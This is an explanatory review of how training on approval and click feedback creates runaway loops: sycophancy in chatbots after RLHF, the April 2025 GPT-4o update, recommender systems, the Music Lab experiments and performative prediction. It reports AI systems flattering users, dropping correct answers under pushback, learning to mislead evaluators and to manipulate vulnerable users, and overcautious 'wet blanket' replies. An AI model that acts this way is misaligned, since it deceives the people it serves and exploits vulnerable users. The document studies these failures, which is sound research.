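If the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first, ln(P/(1 − P)). The tilt is then the average of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction, with the agreeing answer first. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, give no information about which group raters prefer.

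The tilt is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, raters still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the tilt is about −0.09 and weak training would reduce sycophancy. Real reward models also reproduce raters' choices imperfectly, so Shapira and colleagues can guarantee the direction of the change in sycophancy only when the raters' bias is large compared with the model's error.

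There is good evidence that raters lean towards agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and then examined existing comparison data. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, answers in that data that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. This held after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

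Raters might choose answers that agree with a user's mistake because those answers seem kinder, or because the raters share the misconception. Neither reason requires raters to favour one side of a dispute. They can reward agreement both with a user who thinks sugar is harmful and with one who thinks it is harmless, so collecting questions from both sides does not remove the bias towards agreement.

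Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person is the most likely to hold the false belief. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are a worse source of training data than paid raters, since every thumbs-up comes from the person who asked. Claude's users gave risky conversations above-average approval, which fits the conjecture but can't confirm it.

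### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's tentative opinion ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

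The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, while the corrections scored higher on most prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, so a bigger model did not help within this range of sizes.

The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour, using *best-of-N* selection. A model writes N answers to a question, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. Increasing N acts like increasing β, but without retraining. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the rest.

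The same reward model measured the tilt toward agreement and picked the winning answers, so some match was expected. But the tilt was measured on staged answers, and a different model wrote the answers for the selection test, so the result shows that the tilt carries over to ordinary answers. The staging is also the main weakness of the 30–40% figure. An instruction to support the user probably produces a warmer and more assertive style, which a reward model may score higher whether or not the answer agrees with the user. At least one question ("What is your favorite color?") has no correct answer. The figure also may not apply to the much larger, private reward models that companies often use.

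There is less evidence from full training. Shapira and colleagues compared one model before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards. Two experiments from 2024 suggest approval training can also cause harms beyond simple agreement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people with limited time judge answers to reading and programming problems. After training, the models convinced people more often without being right more often, and people accepted more of the wrong answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A test that averaged over all users could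 easily miss such behaviour.

### A penalty for agreement

The obvious fix is to lower the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues calculate by how much. They look for the model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. They prove that training reaches this model if the reward r is replaced with r − λA on questions that contain a false belief, where A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers. If the average is already higher for correcting answers, λ is zero.

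In the sugar example, λ is 0.5 at every level of pressure, which cancels the tilt and keeps the share of wrong answers at 30%. The penalty stops training from making the error more common but does not reduce its original rate. Getting below 30% would require a larger penalty.

Shapira and colleagues did not try the penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, but agreement can be hard to detect. People often imply a belief without stating it, and a chatbot can endorse one by choosing which facts to mention. If the detector misses such answers, training will favour them because they keep the high score without the penalty.

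The detector also has to distinguish false beliefs from true ones, because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. The penalty is therefore easier to apply to quiz questions with known answers than to advice about a marriage or a career.

### Agreement that raters did not ask for

Sycophancy can begin before a model is trained on human approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, from those trained only to predict text to the final releases. Even the text-prediction models shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Training on approval therefore starts with a model that already gives some agreeing answers.

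Another kind of agreement with mistakes appeared later in training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the text predictors mostly kept it. Every version with further training abandoned it more often than its text predictor, including versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet trained on comparisons. Training on comparisons then reduced the problem in one family, Tülu 3, but made it worse in another, OLMo 2.

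Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that training on comparisons between answers can increase agreement with mistakes even when the comparisons do not favour it. They studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data, and measured how often the model dropped a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% when the developers trained it on comparisons with direct preference optimisation, which does not use a separate reward model. When only one of the two answers in a comparison endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

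OLMo 3's sycophancy seems to come from which models wrote the answers in its training data. In about half of the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a very small model wrote every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users, and OLMo 3 apparently picked up this trait along with the large model's other habits. When the researchers swapped the labels, so training favoured the small model's answers, the sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%. No small set of bad examples was responsible, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious-looking comparisons did not reduce the sycophancy.

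Blank and colleagues showed that sycophancy can rise after training even when nobody involved has rewarded agreement, though they studied fairly small models and multiple-choice questions. To blame approval for such a rise, a researcher therefore also has to show that the approval data favoured agreement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

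The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI already trained its models on several signals, including whether answers were correct and safe. It believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changing the weights of two reward signals can make training increase sycophancy, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 1.0 higher than corrections. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the total favours corrections by 0.12 and training reduces sycophancy. At 40%, the total favours agreement by 0.16 and training increases it. These figures are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

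User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the update. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Its other automated tests also looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

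The episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The company also withdrew the model within days, so there is no sign that the model's answers changed later ratings or that another round of training built on them. The case is strong evidence that a company can select a more sycophantic model because users like it, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings made the model sycophantic.

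OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That change helps only with errors that users eventually notice. The later GPT-5 system card describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

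### Sycophancy in 2026 models

More recent chatbots still give way to users who persist. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who was sure of a mistaken belief and offered a new argument for it at every turn, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions based on a factual error and 100 based on a stereotype. They counted a chatbot as having "collapsed" when it asserted the false claim as its own view, without conditions.

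| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

For each model, the false-fact columns include 2 to 8 questions on which its first answer already lacked the correct fact. The remaining collapses are hard to attribute to ignorance. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, maintained this for eleven turns, and gave in on the twelfth. In its written reasoning at that point, it called agreement a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Among models whose reasoning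 the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed.

Few real users argue the same point 25 times, so the figures for 5 turns are probably a better guide to everyday use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, although a human checker agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time. The setting may also matter. Tang and colleagues gave every model the same minimal instructions, but *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that chat apps and developer interfaces give different results.

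The *SPINE* figures describe finished products, so they can't show how much of the behaviour came from training on approval. Some companies still use human choices in that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, says that paid workers still help improve its models by choosing the answers they prefer. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 asserted low-harm falsehoods more readily than its recent models when its standing instructions told it to, which is deference to the company deploying the model rather than to the user.

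Developers can reduce sycophancy, but they can also overcorrect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The newer model also gave slightly more of what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which excessively discourage, dismiss or moralise at the user.

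## How a ranking system learns from its own choices

A news feed, online shop or video site gets most of its feedback on the items it shows, whereas a chatbot's developer can ask raters to compare any two answers. The site's data therefore reflect its earlier rankings as well as its users' tastes, so a bias can grow even if every user judges every item fairly.

### What click data leave out

People click more on items near the top of a list partly because of where those items are, an effect called *position bias*. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) approximates it by multiplying an item's appeal by its rank to the power −0.8. An item ranked second then has 57% of the weight it would have in first place, an item ranked fifth has 28%, and an item ranked tenth has 16%. An item's click count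 therefore depends on where the system put it as well as on how much people like it.

*Popularity bias* is a system's tendency to show popular items more than users' tastes would justify. One cause is that the system has more data on them. If 500 of 1,000 viewers liked one film and two of four viewers liked another, the approval rates are equal, but many systems score the second film lower because only four people have watched it. The first film then gains more viewers, which gives the system even more data on it.

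Clicks also give no information about items that a user never saw. If engineers count every missing click as a sign of dislike, the system pushes unseen items further down the ranking. If they ignore missing clicks, the system learns nothing about those items.

These gaps can make a recommender look better than it is. Chaney and colleagues point out that a test on old user data favours recommenders similar to the one running when users produced the data. For example, researchers often test new methods on ratings from MovieLens, a site that recommends films by comparing users' ratings. Methods that work the same way will probably do well in such tests, whether or not they serve users better.

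### How an early lead persists between equal articles

A ranking system scores items by how likely users are to click on them and shows the highest-scoring ones most prominently. Users click on some of what they see, the company retrains the system on those clicks, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a health website has two articles about sugar and children's behaviour that are equally accurate and equally appealing. 10% of the readers who notice an article click on it, and the site puts the article with more clicks at the top. All of the site's 1,000 daily visitors notice the top article, and 57% also notice the second. By chance, article A starts with 12 clicks and article B with 10.

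On the first day A gets 100 clicks and B gets 57, which raises A's share of all clicks from 55% to 63%. The share then levels off just below 64%, and B can't catch up, because A keeps getting 100 clicks for every 57 that B gets. Readers never preferred A, and an impartial selection would have given each article half the clicks.

The outcome is more extreme if the site has room for only one article. Suppose it first tries each article on 20 visitors, and A happens to get three clicks and B one. The measured click rates are 15% and 5%, although the true rate for both is 10%. From then on, the site shows only the article with the higher measured rate. As more people see A, its measured rate falls to about 10%, but B's stays at 5% because nobody sees it. B would probably stay hidden even if its true rate were 12%.

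Retraining therefore corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. The average error in the site's two estimates halves, from 5 percentage points to 2.5, so its predictions seem to improve even though it has stopped showing one of two equal articles. The site could discover the mistake by sometimes choosing an article at random, though it might lose a few clicks.

### When interests drift without limit

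The articles' appeal stayed fixed in this example. If seeing an item also changes how much people want it, the loop can move their tastes as well. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out conditions under which such a change never stops. They represent a user's interest in an item by a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike, which can change each time the system shows the item. The simplest version has no randomness:

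new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + c

Here k is how strongly the current interest affects the change, and c is a constant push. Suppose c is zero. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 117 after 50 showings, and an interest of −1 falls to −117. If k is −0.1, both shrink almost to zero, as interest might when someone tires of a song. In general, interest settles when k is between −2 and 0 and grows without limit when k is above 0. The same recommendations can therefore produce extreme tastes in some users and indifference in others.

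Jiang and colleagues also allow for chance and distinguish two kinds of drift. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if it eventually passes any limit, however large, even if it comes back in between, and *strongly degenerate* if it moves towards an extreme and does not return.

Weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. A number that rises or falls by one with each coin toss meets this condition, so weak degeneracy is not evidence that recommendations reinforce anything. Strong degeneracy does require reinforcement. Interest must rise on average by more than some fixed amount once it is high enough, and fall on average by more than that amount once it is low enough. Each step must also be limited in size.

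Both results assume that the system keeps showing the item forever and that a reaction to one item does not affect interest in others. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) extends the analysis to users whose interests also shift at random.

The recommender affects how fast a user's interests drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds, and whose interests changed slightly with each click or lack of one. Interests drifted under all five recommenders tested, including one that picked items at random, but drift was slowest under the random one. A recommender given the user's exact interests caused faster drift than two that had to learn them from clicks. More accurate prediction can therefore speed up drift, because the system finds items the user already likes and keeps reinforcing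 those interests.

### A recommender that generalises between items

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that this model differs from real recommenders, which do not show every item endlessly and which use a reaction to one crime film to predict reactions to others. They therefore studied *matrix factorisation*, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. One number might record how comic a film is, and the matching number how much a user likes comedy. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get a score, which it converts into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. After each reaction, it adjusts the user's numbers.

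The crucial assumption is that a user's real chance of liking an item is always more extreme than the system predicts, higher if the score is positive and lower if it is negative. The difference shrinks for very high or very low scores, on the grounds that people with firm opinions are harder to influence.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system then keeps adjusting unless all the user's numbers are zero, which describes someone with no preferences. From any other starting point, the overall size of the user's numbers grows with every expected update, provided the items vary enough to cover all the features. They also prove a stronger result, that every item's score moves further from zero, but only for items whose features are uncorrelated and on a common scale. For other data they rely on simulations, in which the average score became more extreme.

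Suppose, in a case with a single feature, that an item's score is 0.5, meaning the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like it. At the level of user sensitivity in the researchers' main simulations, the real chance is 79%. Because the user responds more favourably than predicted, the system raises its prediction to 66%. By then the real chance is 83%, so the next prediction is 70%, and so on.

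In this model, the user's tastes always change before the system can catch up, so the system never finishes learning them. The theorem is less informative than it first appears because its result depends mostly on this assumption about users. The proof can't establish whether real people respond to recommendations this way.

Kalimeris and colleagues also report an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users for whom more than 25% of the videos recommended over a week had contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, the researchers divided the scores of such videos by ten, and they left a similar group's scores unchanged. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The recommender had apparently been showing these people too many such videos,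 even judged by engagement alone. The experiment tested a remedy but did not measure whether earlier recommendations had changed anyone's tastes.

### More similar choices without any change in taste

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour had to come from the recommendations and the data. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item they had not chosen before, guided by a good but imperfect idea of what they would enjoy and by the item's position in the list. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one with perfect information about how much each user would enjoy every item.

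The study measured how alike two users' choices were by calculating the share of items chosen by either user that both had chosen. It then compared this overlap with the overlap under the ideal recommender. Some similarity is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often pick the same things.

When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, after 50 rounds, similar users' choices became slightly too alike, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained them in each of 90 rounds, the excess similarity kept growing with all four common types of recommender, and users' enjoyment did not rise to match. Recommending the most popular items made the whole population most alike. Recommending items whose attributes matched a user's profile had the smallest effect, but still made users more alike than the ideal recommender did.

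The losses were uneven, and users who enjoyed their choices less than they would have with the ideal recommender also tended to choose more like their nearest neighbour. This could mean that a recommender pushes people with unusual tastes towards the majority's choices. However, an inaccurate model of a user's tastes could cause both the poor choices and the similarity, so the pattern does not show that similarity itself did the harm. The comparison with an ideal recommender also cannot show that users would have been better off with no recommendations.

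### More variety for each person, less for the population

Recommendations can increase the variety each person consumes while reducing the variety across the whole group. For example, four listeners might each play two bands that none of the others play, eight in all. If recommendations lead each of them to drop one band and add the same three hit bands, each listener plays four bands instead of two, but the group plays seven instead of eight. Any two listeners, who had no bands in common before, now share three of the five they play between them.

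Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, looked for this pattern in simulations that started from real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of choices with eight recommenders, which they retrained every month. The adoption rate, which is the share of choices that users took from a list of 20 recommendations, ranged from 0 to 1. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it.

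| Effect of a higher adoption rate after two years | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of each person's consumption | Slightly more even at full adoption | Much more even |
| Concentration across the population | Higher for most recommenders | Little change |
| Overlap between users' choices | More than doubles for three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |

In the most extreme case on Amazon, the population's Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. With the same recommender, for example, purchases of coffee rose 36% and purchases of an electrical outlet fell 86% when the adoption rate went from 0.2 to 0.8. A more even spread for individuals did not always mean they discovered anything new. Under this recommender, Last.fm users mostly redistributed their listening among artists they already played.

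Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each simulation month by month and found that individual consumption became steadily more concentrated at every adoption rate. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop erodes it over time.

But the adoption rates included zero, at which users ignored the recommendations, so the recommender cannot explain all of the decline. Part of it may come from the rule for users' independent choices, which drew 40% of their options from their own past favourites and 40% from generally popular items. Comparing adoption rates is a better test of the recommender's effect, and it mostly points towards more even individual consumption.

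These simulations produce different results partly because they rest on different assumptions about how people choose. Chaney's simulated users could never pick the same item twice, so they could not develop a habit, while Barlacchi's could make repeat purchases, such as buying coffee every week. In Jiang's simulation, clicking on some items increased the user's interest in them. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the model of user choice significantly changed the predicted diversity. Only experiments with people can show which assumptions are realistic.

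### The Music Lab

Real markets run only once, so it is hard to tell whether a hit song succeeded on merit or because of an early lead. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same market several times in parallel. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

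Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used these people's downloads as a measure of each song's quality. Everyone else entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song did better in some worlds than in others. In the second experiment, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, as in a simple ranking system. Success became even more unequal and varied more between worlds. The second experiment cannot separate the influence of the download counts from position bias, but many real rankings combine the two.

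Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. A company that saw only one of the worlds could easily have mistaken its chart for a record of what people liked.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected only which songs participants tried, not whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. The early lead therefore worked mainly through exposure, as in the example of the two articles.

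### Turning the chart upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether a false popularity ranking could become true, as in Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. In a market with 12,207 participants, they inverted the real order of popularity so that the least popular songs appeared most popular.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted order did not last across the whole market. The false ranking also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success. It even reduced total downloads, the measure of satisfaction, so a company that tracked them might have noticed that something was wrong.

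*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how such a recovery can happen in a population where many people follow the crowd but a substantial number choose the better option anyway. Their choices narrow the gap in popularity, which gives later arrivals more reason to choose the better option too. This requires enough people to come across the better option. Music Lab participants could scroll through all 48 songs, but a large video site has too many videos for anyone to do that.

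*The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* models the Music Lab and suggests that showing people what others chose can help a market if the site ranks songs by their estimated performance. Download counts then draw more attention to songs that people like once they hear them.

These experiments measure quality by what people choose when they cannot see others' choices, which is reasonable for songs. But if parents who read both an accurate article about sugar and a false one prefer the false one, even a ranking that fully corrected for the effects of early chance would put the false article at the top.

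### A single false vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested a much smaller intervention on a news discussion site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave each new comment a false up-vote, a false down-vote or no vote, so differences in quality could not explain the results. The site did not sort comments by score, so position bias could not explain them either.

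The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, according to the forum post *Meta*, which quotes the paper. Taylor reports in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that these comments ended up with scores about 25% higher on average.

False down-votes had no such lasting effect. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they attracted more down-votes but even more up-votes, and the final scores did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments. Users seem to have defended comments that looked unfairly treated, while few objected to undeserved praise. The effect of a false up-vote varied with the topic and with whether the voter counted the commenter as a friend or an enemy.

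If the same asymmetry holds elsewhere, people trying to manipulate a ranking will gain more by voting up their own posts than by voting down their rivals'. On a site that also sorted comments by score, position bias would add to the effect, because an early up-vote would bring a comment more readers as well as a better reception. A comment with an early down-vote might drop down the page before enough people had seen it to correct the score.

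## Performative prediction and repeated retraining

The simulations of ranking systems disagreed largely because each assumed a different kind of user. The theory of performative prediction does not specify users' psychology. Researchers use it to prove results about *retraining*, which means fitting a model again on data gathered while its earlier version was in use. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the field. A newer result by Moritz Hardt, one of the field's founders, bears directly on whether runaway feedback is inevitable.

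### A model that changes its own data

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a company uses. Perdomo and colleagues replace this assumption with a map, D(θ), where θ is a model's settings and D(θ) is the data that appear once people are using that model. On a video site, D(θ) depends on θ because the site promotes videos it expects people to watch. The map can represent any kind of reaction. Fybish and Susnjak, for example, describe patients who might exaggerate their symptoms so that a hospital's model classes them as high-risk and they get extra care.

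*Performative risk* is a model's average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A company can check whether its model is stable using the data it already has, but finding the optimal model would require judging each candidate on the data that candidate would create.

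An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose half of a video site's viewers are fans and half are not. Without the site's influence, 60% of fans and 40% of other viewers would finish a video. For every percentage point the site's prediction is above or below 50%, its promotion moves the actual figure 0.3 points in the same direction.

The site's first model predicts that 60% and 40% of viewers will finish. Once it is in use, 63% and 37% finish, so the site retrains the model to predict those figures, and the actual figures change again. The process settles at the stable model, whose predictions of 64.3% and 35.7% match the outcomes.

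The optimal model predicts that 75% of one group and 25% of the other will finish, but 67.5% and 32.5% then do. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because its predictions widen the gap between the two groups, which makes each viewer's behaviour easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, calls this *steering* and distinguishes it from *learning*, which means predicting well under current conditions. A company that looks only at prediction error can't tell how much of an improvement came from steering and how much from learning.

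### When retraining settles

Economists had asked much earlier whether a public forecast can come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern thought it impossible in 1928, because people would act on the forecast and invalidate it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that some forecast will come true even after people react to it, if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and one of 100% can't be too low, so some forecast in that range must match the vote that results from publishing it.

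That proof does not show how to find such a forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining will find a stable model, and that there is only one, if ε < γ/L. The three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the settings of two models are a distance d apart, the data they bring about differ by at most ε × d. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance that someone would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.
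- L, the smoothness of the loss. If the data or the model's settings change by a small amount, the slope of the loss changes by at most L times that amount.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. Plotted against the model's settings, the loss must be shaped like a bowl, with a slope that rises by at least γ for each unit of distance. A bowl with a flat bottom does not qualify.

If two versions of a model are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slope of the loss differs by at most Lεd. Because that slope rises at a rate of at least γ, the difference moves the lowest point of the loss by at most Lεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two versions by at most εL/γ. If this ratio is below 1, all versions move towards the same point. With a ratio of 0.3, five rounds remove more than 99% of the original distance.

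For a model that predicts a single number with squared-error loss, γ and L are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means the data must move less than the model did.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose a school predicts whether a student will graduate and gives extra help if the predicted chance is below one half. The student graduates only with that help. If the model predicts that the student will drop out, the school helps and the student graduates. The next version therefore predicts graduation, so the school withdraws the help and the student drops out. Retraining alternates between the two predictions forever. The cut-off causes this, because a slight change in the prediction can reverse the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are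 common in practice, because people often act on a prediction only when it passes a threshold.

The theorem does not directly cover chatbots either, because the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its settings.

### Accurate because people changed

A company can test whether its model is stable by training the best model it can on fresh data and checking whether the new model beats the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no other model does better on the data that a stable model brings about.

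The chatbot that blames sugar could pass this test. If its answers have made parents more certain that sugar is to blame, they will approve of those answers, as the company's model predicts, and new data will confirm the prediction. The data don't show how parents would have reacted if the chatbot had explained the trials as often and as confidently.

A stable model can even have the highest prediction error of any available model. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) constructs an event whose chance of happening stays within one percentage point of whatever the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 0%, the event happens 1% of the time, which makes it almost perfectly predictable. If the forecaster announces about 50%, it happens about half the time. The second forecast is *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts,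 and the forecaster would see no reason to change it. Yet its average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here, while the first forecast's is 0.01. An observer who saw only the forecasts and outcomes would conclude that the event was a coin toss.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the model influences the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the loss is strongly convex and does not react too sharply to changes in the data, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most a constant times ε. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when influence is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, for ε between γ/(2L) and γ/L, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, so convergence is not evidence that a model is good.

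Even a performatively optimal model would be good only at predicting. The hospital model whose forecasts of death lead doctors to withdraw treatment would have an excellent record of prediction. Performative risk measures error in predicting the outcome, not whether the outcome was good for anyone or, where the outcome is approval, whether the approved answer was true.

### What survives retraining

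Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, writes the average measured outcome as s + b × f, where f is the model's prediction. The *stable signal*, s, does not depend on the model in use, and the *feedback strength*, b, is how much the prediction moves the outcome. In Hardt's main example, the outcome is how long people watch a video. Here s might reflect the video's quality, and b is positive because a site shows videos more prominently when it expects people to watch them for longer.

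A model that minimises squared error predicts the average outcome. If version t predicts f(t), the average outcome while it is in use is s + b × f(t), and this is what the next version learns:

f(t+1) = s + b × f(t)

Retraining stops changing the prediction when f = s + b × f, which gives f = s/(1 − b). Subtracting this fixed point from both sides of the update shows what happens on the way there:

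f(t+1) − s/(1 − b) = b × [f(t) − s/(1 − b)]

Each round multiplies the remaining gap by b, so the gap shrinks to zero if b is strictly between −1 and 1. When b is negative, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted light traffic, the predictions alternate between too high and too low. When b is 1, each round adds s to the prediction, so it never settles. When b is above 1, the prediction grows by more each round.

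The video site with two groups of viewers follows the same rule. In that example, s is 0.1 (the distance between 60% and 50%) and b is 0.3, so the fixed point is 0.1/0.7, or 14.3 percentage points above 50%.

If b is the same for every item, the fixed point is each item's stable signal multiplied by 1/(1 − b), so the items end up ranked by their stable signals. This holds even when the stable signal is a small part of what the company measures. Hardt shows that if clicks depend 90% on the site's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

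It can take a while, though. Suppose b is 0.9 and two items would settle at 0.6 and 0.4, but the site starts by predicting 0 for the better one and 1 for the worse one. The better item moves ahead only in the 18th round, so a site that retrained monthly would rank the two in the wrong order for about a year and a half.

### Controlling feedback stronger than one

Engineers often add a penalty for large predictions to a model's training, a technique called *regularisation*. Its usual purpose is to stop a model from fitting accidents in its data. Hardt shows that it also controls feedback. If the penalty is δ × f², the best prediction is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, so the update becomes:

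f(t+1) = (s + b × f(t))/(1 + δ)

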